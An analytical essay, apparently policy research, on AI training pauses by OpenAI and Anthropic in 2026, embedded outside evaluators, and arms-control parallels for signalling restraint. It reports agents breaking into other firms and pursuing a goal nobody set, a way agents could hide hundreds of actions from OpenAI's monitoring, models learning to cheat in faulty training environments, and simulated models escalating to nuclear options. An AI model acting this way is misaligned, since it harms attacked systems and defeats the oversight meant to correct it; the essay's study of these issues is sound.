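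In November Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model and said no incident had caused it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company pushed back pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, by at least six weeks. It also added a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What went on | Who outside could check | Ended? |
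|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Nobody with that task | Mostly |
| OpenAI, September | Work with tools on the most capable models | Apparently, work without tools | Nobody with that task | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer tests | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Other work on the models | The outside testers, for their own tests | Yes |
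| Anthropic, summer training | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Other reinforcement learning | Nobody with that task | Mostly |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Other research and products | Evaluators working inside the company | Not by the end of November |

According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The visit probably overlapped with part of OpenAI's summer pause, but the researchers' task did not include confirming which training runs had stopped. They reviewed the company's monitoring software and found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production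 safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

### A pause the company had to make

A company whose agents have just broken into other firms has many reasons to pause training, whatever it thinks about the AI race. It faces lawsuits, angry customers and the chance of a second attack, and its engineers can't fix a test environment while agents are still using it. Rivals therefore learn little about its intentions from the pause.

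After an incident like the one in July, a rival learns more if a company keeps training than if it pauses. Suppose the rival is 40% confident that the company would give up some of its lead for safety. If 95% of such cautious companies would pause after the incident, and perhaps 80% of reckless ones would too, then seeing a pause raises the rival's confidence only to 44%. Seeing the company keep training would lower it to 14%.

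Now suppose that nothing has gone wrong, and that only 30% of cautious companies and 5% of reckless ones would pause. A pause would raise the rival's confidence that the company is cautious to 80%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would show a similar contrast with a pause after an accident, because an accident gives both kinds of company the same reason to stop.

OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, which had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, because of what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI was following its own safety rules, which required stronger protection for a model this capable. It could have rewritten those rules, and keeping them when they become expensive is better evidence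 of restraint than stopping after a break-in. But OpenAI also judged for itself whether Astra was capable enough to trigger them and whether the new safeguards were good enough, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applied them.

In April, before its July incidents, Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after finding that they were multiplying faster than its staff could vet them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments then in use. Rivals could not have taken the freeze as a signal at the time, because Anthropic disclosed it only in August. A company that cared only about model quality might have done the same, because a model trained in faulty environments can learn to cheat instead of doing the task.

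The delay that Anthropic announced in November comes closest to a pause offered to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the rules he wants governments to impose on every leading developer. But the six-week delay is measured against a schedule that only Anthropic has seen. A company that was still waiting for new chips or preparing its data could announce the same delay without giving anything up. The Straits Times also reported that the share price rose, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much.

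### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios contrasted this reversal with OpenAI's slowdown in August.

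Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Amodei made a similar case in November. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

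A developer that stopped training alone for a year would probably lose its best researchers and customers, and with them its influence over how others behave. This argument is much weaker against a short pause. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had not visibly lost its place after two weeks without some kinds of training. But Anthropic had paused some training in the same period, so OpenAI's experience does not show what would happen to a company that paused while its main rival did not.

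In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that China matters but thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that there are ways to manage the risk of a Chinese developer pushing ahead. He also repeats a question the writer Scott Alexander had asked Amodei, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone who mattered joined it. Amodei's answer would help outsiders interpret his position. If he objects only to pausing alone, he could say that he would stop when the others did, and rivals would know what to offer him. If he would object even to a joint pause, because he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to delay, the danger of falling behind is not his main reason.

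Any developer, including a reckless one, can argue that it shouldn't pause alone. If all of them do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that everyone did, as in the security dilemma. Rivals also learn little from a developer's promise to pause only with a comfortable lead, because that is when it gives up the least by pausing.

Anthropic also made its future promises less credible by withdrawing a public pledge less than two months before it announced Mythos. A rival could reasonably conclude that the company's written limits may last only until they constrain it. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change before any breach, whereas a dishonest company could have kept the promise on paper and quietly ignored it. Outsiders will find it harder to hold Amodei to his new assurance that Anthropic would stop. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong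 about safety, and without one, outsiders cannot tell when he should have stopped.

### One step taken alone

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He had thought the calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to reveal how dangerous ones would behave. He argued that current models give researchers plenty to study, so extra time would now be useful.

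Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that they seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting evaluators. The evaluators would have the same access as an employee and would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, including during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

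Letting evaluators in does not slow development. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He called the evaluators the key to making any promise about pace verifiable, because someone has to confirm that a company is keeping to the slower schedule it claims. This is demonstrative verification, and it may be a better signal than the pauses, since a company that cuts corners has more to fear from a resident inspector than a careful company does. Both kinds of company risk losing trade secrets, though, and Anthropic could decide what the evaluators would see.

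Altman replied at once. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

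Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In his view, each company can decide when to wait. Some may wait, as Meta did, but rivals cannot tell such a delay from an ordinary late launch, and a company that fears being overtaken has less reason to wait if nobody else has promised to.

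Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers of Amodei's essay saw it as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's planned public share sale. It also reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development through technological barriers and regulation. The newspaper's accusation had some basis, because Amodei proposed cooperating with China and restricting its access to advanced chips in the same essay. Americans saw a similar weakness in Gorbachev's nuclear test halt, which would also have hindered Reagan's missile defence programme.

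### Did the evaluators arrive?

On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of how the models work.

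OpenAI took 65 days, announcing agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR would examine alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research would look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, Goodfire would analyse models during training, and Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research said it would send six people for four months with "scoped rules of access", and that OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly describe the limits on its work.

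Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers said the arrangement fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

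Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme because nobody forced the company to start it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord on AI safety, which six companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also thinks Anthropic has not given full employee-like access, because even a company acting in good faith has trade secrets to protect.

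OpenAI therefore matched Anthropic's step only in part. Altman's promise came almost immediately and required nothing of OpenAI. Giving access took effort and reduced the company's secrecy, and that access came more slowly and was narrower. There were similar gaps between promise and action after Bush and Gorbachev's exchange of 1991. The arrangement still improves on what outsiders had in August. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator studying OpenAI's largest training run should at least notice if the company stops it.

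### What a two-week halt costs

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, scores leading models on a single index. The median time a model has spent at the top of that index is about seven weeks. If a developer releases a model two weeks late and its rivals keep to their schedules, the model leads for five weeks instead of seven, which shortens a typical lead by 29%. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would shorten it by at least 86%.

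The 29% figure is too high for OpenAI's summer pause, for several reasons. The company stopped only some reinforcement learning, and researchers could do other useful work in the meantime, so the pause may have delayed Astra's release by less than two weeks. Anthropic was also holding back some training. If both companies lose the same amount of time, neither gains on the other, although other developers gain on both. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges that Anthropic's pause was smaller than OpenAI's, so the losses probably did not cancel out completely. The index also measures how long a model leads, not how long a company does, so it counts a lead as over when a developer replaces its own best model, even though the company is still ahead.

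Other factors make the figure too low. Reinforcement learning comes near the end of a model's development, when little time is left to make up a delay. Seven weeks is the median lead, and a model that would have led for three weeks loses two-thirds of its lead. If a company uses its newest model to build the next one, the pause delays both.

The largest omission may be the computing power used by the monitoring that OpenAI introduced during the pause. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. A company with a fixed computing budget that monitored everything could do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much work as before, losing the equivalent of two weeks' work every 12 weeks. OpenAI monitors only part of its computing, so it loses less than this, but the loss continues for as long as the monitoring does. In Quek's terms, the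 monitoring is an instalment cost and the pause is a sunk cost. A rival that counted only the two weeks of the pause would underestimate how much OpenAI gave up.

A pause can be a poor signal even when a company gives up a lot to make it. OpenAI also gained from stopping in the summer of 2026, because its engineers needed the time to prevent another attack, and a reckless company would have needed it too. OpenAI's net loss may have been close to zero.

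### Beside the Soviet test halt

The Soviet halt in nuclear testing was also a pause that the sender could end at any time, and Washington mostly dismissed it.

| | Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Anthropic's delay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Eight days before it began | Mostly afterwards | When it was under way or about to begin |
| Offer to rivals | To continue if the United States stopped too | None | Part of a proposal to bind all leading developers |
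| Length | Nearly 19 months | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | At least six weeks |
| How outsiders could check | Seismometers | Trust in the company | Evaluators inside the company |
| Rival's conduct | More than 20 American tests | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents | No matching delay announced by the end of November |
| What ended it | An American test | Stricter security and monitoring | Still in force at the end of November |

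Unlike Gorbachev, who made a political offer, OpenAI paused to fix its own safeguards. It did not ask anyone to join and ended the pause when the safeguards were ready, so rivals had no offer to respond to. In the same August post, Anthropic distinguished a single company's decisions to put safety before speed from coordination across the field, which it said should be "legible and verifiable". Its own summer pauses were of the first kind, and it did not present them as anything more.

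Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing became more convincing the longer the Americans kept testing. A two-week pause ends before similar pressure to resume has built up. Anthropic's delay could come to resemble Gorbachev's halt if its rivals release stronger models while it waits.

Reagan suspected that the Soviets had finished their tests for the year, and a sceptic could raise a similar doubt about OpenAI. It was close to releasing Astra when it stopped, and the large runs it held back longest were for future versions of the model, so it could have had most of what it needed for its next product and paused work on the one after. Smaller runs for Astra stopped as well, and OpenAI wrote that the delays had come at "great cost" to its research, but outsiders could not check this, just as they could not check Gorbachev's similar claim in 1985.

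The greatest disadvantage of an AI pause, compared with a halt to nuclear testing, is that violations are harder to detect. American seismometers could pick up all but the smallest Soviet tests. Satellites can show that a data centre is drawing power, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The nearest equivalent to the seismometers that American scientists installed in Kazakhstan is the METR team inside Anthropic. Like those scientists, the team is there by invitation, can watch only where its host allows, and covers only some of the places where a rival might fear hidden work. A Chinese developer also has little reason to trust an American non-profit's account of an American company's work.

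## Which features of the historical cases could AI developers or governments reproduce?

An AI company or a government can copy some features of past restraint simply by deciding to. It can warn a rival privately, let inspectors in, or repeat a step until others expect it. Giving up something valuable permanently and publicly is much harder, because AI has many civilian uses, is easy to copy and is still improving quickly.

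| Feature | For a company | For a government |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost | Possible, through lost sales or a lost lead | Possible, but nobody will give up civilian AI wholesale |
| Irreversibility | Weak, since copies of a model may survive | Better, if it gives up chips or buildings |
| Visibility | Good for launches, poor for training | Good for laws and data centres, poor for secret projects |
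| Timing | A few weeks after a launch | Poor while capabilities keep rising |
| Private notice | Easy, but competition law limits deals with rivals | Easy |
| Invited inspection | Already happening | Possible, at some risk to secrets |
| Repetition | Easy, because companies release models often | Possible until a new leader changes course |

### Could anyone give up something that hurts?

Germ weapons had no civilian use, so Nixon could renounce them without closing any businesses. AI models write software, answer customers' questions and help scientists. A company or country that gave up powerful AI altogether would lose these benefits. Such a sacrifice would be a very convincing signal, but hardly anyone is likely to make it.

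Gorbachev's troop cuts suggest a way to signal restraint while giving up less. He withdrew tank divisions and river-crossing units, which an invader needs more than a defender does. The AI equivalent would be giving up an ability that matters mainly to attackers, but few AI abilities are so clearly more useful for attack than for defense. For example, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix security holes in Firefox, and a hostile user could have used the same ability to break in. A company can turn away certain customers or train its models to refuse certain requests, but it keeps the ability and can reverse these restrictions later.

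It is also hard to give up a model irreversibly. Each South African bomb required its own uranium, but a second copy of a model's weights takes up only storage. A company could delete a model in front of witnesses and keep a copy on a drive elsewhere, which nobody could detect from its electricity use until someone ran the model. Even if the company deleted every copy, its engineers would still know how to train the model again, so it would lose only the cost of retraining.

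Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because they are scarce, physical and slow to make. A company or government that handed some over would lose computing power it could not quickly replace.

### Is this a good time?

AI capabilities are still rising, so they have not reached the plateau that Bidgood and Revill think favours unilateral steps. A company comes closest to a plateau just after it releases its best model. Kennedy similarly stopped atmospheric testing after a long test series. But leads in AI last only weeks, so rivals will expect any pause to be short.

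The speed of AI progress also favours acting alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may change greatly while diplomats are still negotiating. A unilateral step can take effect within days, but it can also go out of date quickly. For example, a promise not to train models above a certain size means less once smaller models can do the same work.

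Governments have often acted alone because a problem could not wait. Bush acted in 1991 partly because he worried about Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. A serious AI accident might create a similar situation, in which two rivals both want a fast solution. As with the training pauses of 2026, however, a step that an accident forces on everyone shows little about what each of them intends.

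### Notice, inspectors and habit

In the annex to Bidgood and Revill, Tong Zhao argues that governments spoil good initiatives by rushing to claim credit for them. He advises them to be the "unsung hero" and work through low-profile channels. Keeping a low profile is harder for a company, which has to explain delays to customers and investors. A private agreement with competitors to hold back products could also break American competition law. A company can more safely confide in its own government or in outside evaluators.

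Companies have made more progress with inspection, since METR already works inside Anthropic. A government that invited foreigners into its data centres would risk losing technical secrets, though it could start with a building it no longer needed. Patton and Podvig (2025) describe in *Verification Without a Treaty* how France dismantled its plants for making nuclear weapons material and invited observers. They also warn that an invited rival may decline, as Gorbachev did when Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada.

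Repetition suits companies because they release models every few months and so have many chances to keep or break their word. It can also work between governments, though slowly. China has resisted a formal agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches, but Zhao reports that it now gives notice case by case. He credits years of persuasion by other countries. China may equally have found that giving notice serves its own interests by reducing the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding.

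### Whose restraint would Beijing notice?

A rival government may not distinguish between an American company and the American state. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 dissertation by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power, even though DeepMind was based in London. The researchers were writing about AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Their view has some basis, since in July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

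If Anthropic pauses, the Chinese government may see one part of a national programme slowing while the rest continues. Anthropic cannot promise that the Pentagon will not buy from a competitor, or that Congress will not order it to resume. Its restraint is better suited to persuading other companies, which know the market and can judge how much a company gives up by delaying.

Nixon could order the Defense Department to stop making germ weapons because the department owned them, but private companies lead AI development. A president who wanted to promise a limit on AI training would first have to impose it on those companies.

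### Promising not to use an advantage

Governments could instead promise to limit how they use AI, while leaving companies free to build it. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, so a country could race ahead in AI and still practise restraint. They are concerned with a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way across every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI would necessarily provide this advantage, but a rival that feared another state would gain it might start a war to prevent that.

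They describe two obstacles to making the promise credible. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country's conduct today is poor evidence of what it would do once AI had made it far stronger. A penalty that seems enormous now might also seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. The second, the type shift problem, is the risk that a government's leaders or aims will change.

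Their appendix models this as a game in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and its rival must decide whether to attack first. The state gaining the advantage may be restrained or aggressive, and only an aggressive one would benefit from using it.

Suppose a war would be a loss of 2 for the state, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 10 to an aggressive government. An aggressive government that fakes restraint gains 12, because it avoids the war and later exploits the advantage, so only a sunk cost of at least 12 would deter it from faking. A restrained government gains only the 2 from avoiding the war, so it will not accept a sunk cost above 2. Sunk costs therefore cannot distinguish the two governments, and neither can instalment costs.

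This is bleaker than Kydd's result, in which some gesture always separates peaceful players from hostile ones. The results differ because a hostile player in Kydd's game loses more by holding back than a peaceful one does, whereas both types lose the same amount in Patell and Guest's game. A step would also separate the two types in their model if a restrained government lost less than 2 units of payoff by taking it and an aggressive one lost more than 12. The step would have to hurt the aggressive government more than six times as much, which again requires something like the tank divisions of 1988.

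A penalty that falls only on a government that exploits its advantage works better. If the penalty is at least 10, even an aggressive government does no better by exploiting its advantage, so the rival has no reason to attack, although it still doesn't know which kind of government it faces. An aggressive government would reveal itself only if the penalty reached 12 and it also preferred an early war to leaving its advantage unused.

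The authors doubt that ordinary penalties could be this large. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy when the country gains from it, and other states would struggle to punish a country that dominated them. They suggest that the United States could instead offer a deposit by housing many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. They admit that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and that such a plan is far outside normal policy.

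The appendix also gives a formula for type shift, in which a restrained government turns aggressive. The rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a shift is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being exploited. If war is a fifth as bad as being exploited, the rival will tolerate a 20% chance. Patell and Guest say that type shift can undermine the result for penalties, but in that result the penalty already deters aggressive governments, so it would also deter a restrained government that turned aggressive. The formula matters when the penalty is too small to deter a later government, or when the prize has grown since the penalty was set.

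The same formula explains why modest reassurance might be enough. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 70% chance that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. The combined danger is about 25%, above the 20% limit. If diplomacy, laws and a good record lowered the 70% to 50%, the danger would fall to 18%, and the rival would wait. The percentages are invented, but they show that a promise need not be fully convincing to prevent a war.

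Under the strongest kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, the United States would make it difficult or impossible for itself to carry out the threat. For example, developers might build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities, or that refuse to use them whatever the operator asks. But users often get models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone who holds the weights can easily remove a trained refusal. A research model that looks harmless might also help design a weapon, or a successor model not bound by the guarantee. The rival would have to believe both that the models it knows about are safe and that no others exist.

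### What could outsiders check?

Outsiders can see many indirect signs of AI development. Large data centres appear in satellite photographs and add to electricity demand, chip makers keep sales records, and companies advertise jobs. Employees also talk to journalists and change employers. Patton and Podvig say that anyone can be certain the United States has taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships, because its military planning and purchasing are so open, but that confidence about Russia's ships is much lower. For the same reason, American restraint in AI will probably be easier to confirm than Chinese restraint.

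It is much harder to know what the chips are doing. Fujimoto and Benz recall that under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed an instrument to distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous, and research that tries to explain models by their internal workings is not mature enough to settle disputes between experts, let alone governments.

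Patton and Podvig propose ways to carry out demonstrative verification without foreign inspectors. In one example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to load no more than 100. It publishes a list of all the silos, along with coded entries for the 200 empty ones. The codes reveal nothing, but the state cannot change the entries later without outsiders noticing. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects an empty silo, and a day later the state opens it for commercial satellites to photograph. Patton and Podvig think a day is too little time to remove a missile first.

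If the state secretly loaded 150 silos, a quarter of the silos on its "empty" list would contain missiles. Each check would have a 25% chance of finding one, and ten checks over five years would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. To avoid detection, the state would have to unload 50 missiles before every check and reload them afterward, and other countries would probably notice.

A government could use the same method for data centres, by listing halls that it had left without chips or power and opening them to visitors at random. But the method works only if cheating is slow. An operator can stop a training run in minutes and restart it after the visitors have gone, so a spot check cannot show what working chips were doing the day before.

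A 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which Patell and Guest cite, describes six largely independent layers of verification meant to close this gap. Some rely on security features built into the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblower protection programmes. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. A related proposal to build limits on use into the hardware may need several more years of development.

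### Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches

One unilateral promise about military AI has already drawn a matching statement from a rival. In June 2022 Britain promised in its defence policy on AI that humans would always keep political control of its nuclear weapons. That summer, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

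In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to join the United States in saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this at a meeting in Lima on 16 November, but Russia was not part of their statement.

The American and Chinese pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control gave up very little, because even a government bent on conquest would want its own leader, rather than a computer, to decide when to start a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which researchers asked five language models to play national leaders. All five escalated conflicts to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Results like these would give a hostile government as much reason as a peaceful one to keep such models from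 making launch decisions. The pledge is therefore almost no evidence of whether Washington or Beijing means harm, but it can still carry information, because both have an interest in avoiding an accidental launch and in knowing that the other sees the danger.

The Lima statement was also narrower than the Western promise of 2022, because Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the work of informing it. The American military plans to use AI to sort and analyse battlefield information for commanders, in a strategy that also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore make the final choice personally after software had filtered the warnings. Outsiders cannot see how either country's system handles those warnings, and the Lima statement included no way to check.

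### How Beijing has responded

China received the Lima statement better than the 2022 American pledge not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles, which it voted against at the United Nations. Zhao sees the vote as a sign that Moscow and Beijing now oppose even sensible measures more strongly when Washington starts them. He suggests letting countries outside the rivalry, particularly in the Global South, propose new rules. His explanation fits the vote, but it is one scholar's interpretation. China may also have objected because the rule would have limited its own weapons tests, whereas keeping humans in control of nuclear launches required it to give up nothing.

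After Lima, the United States and China did little more together on AI until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments would work out a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that leaving difficult subjects, such as American limits on chip exports, to other meetings might improve the atmosphere. The export limits would still affect how China interprets American reassurances, since the United States would be asking for trust while withholding the hardware China needs to catch up.

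At their summit in Washington in late September, the US and China agreed to hold talks in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not fully agree on what to call the subject. Trump preferred "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue. He described them as an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

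In November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the governments were establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. Neither government has promised in these talks to limit anything it builds.

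The incident channel could still reproduce several features of the older cases. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. The receiving government could check the warning against its own computers, and might also discover break-ins that the other side had failed to mention. An honest warning would put the sender at some disadvantage, because it admits a failure to a rival. The two governments could also repeat the exchange many times at low risk.

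Triolo said both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If American officials gave a detailed warning about how an American AI agent got past a firewall, Beijing would learn the method, so they would have a reason to say as little as possible.
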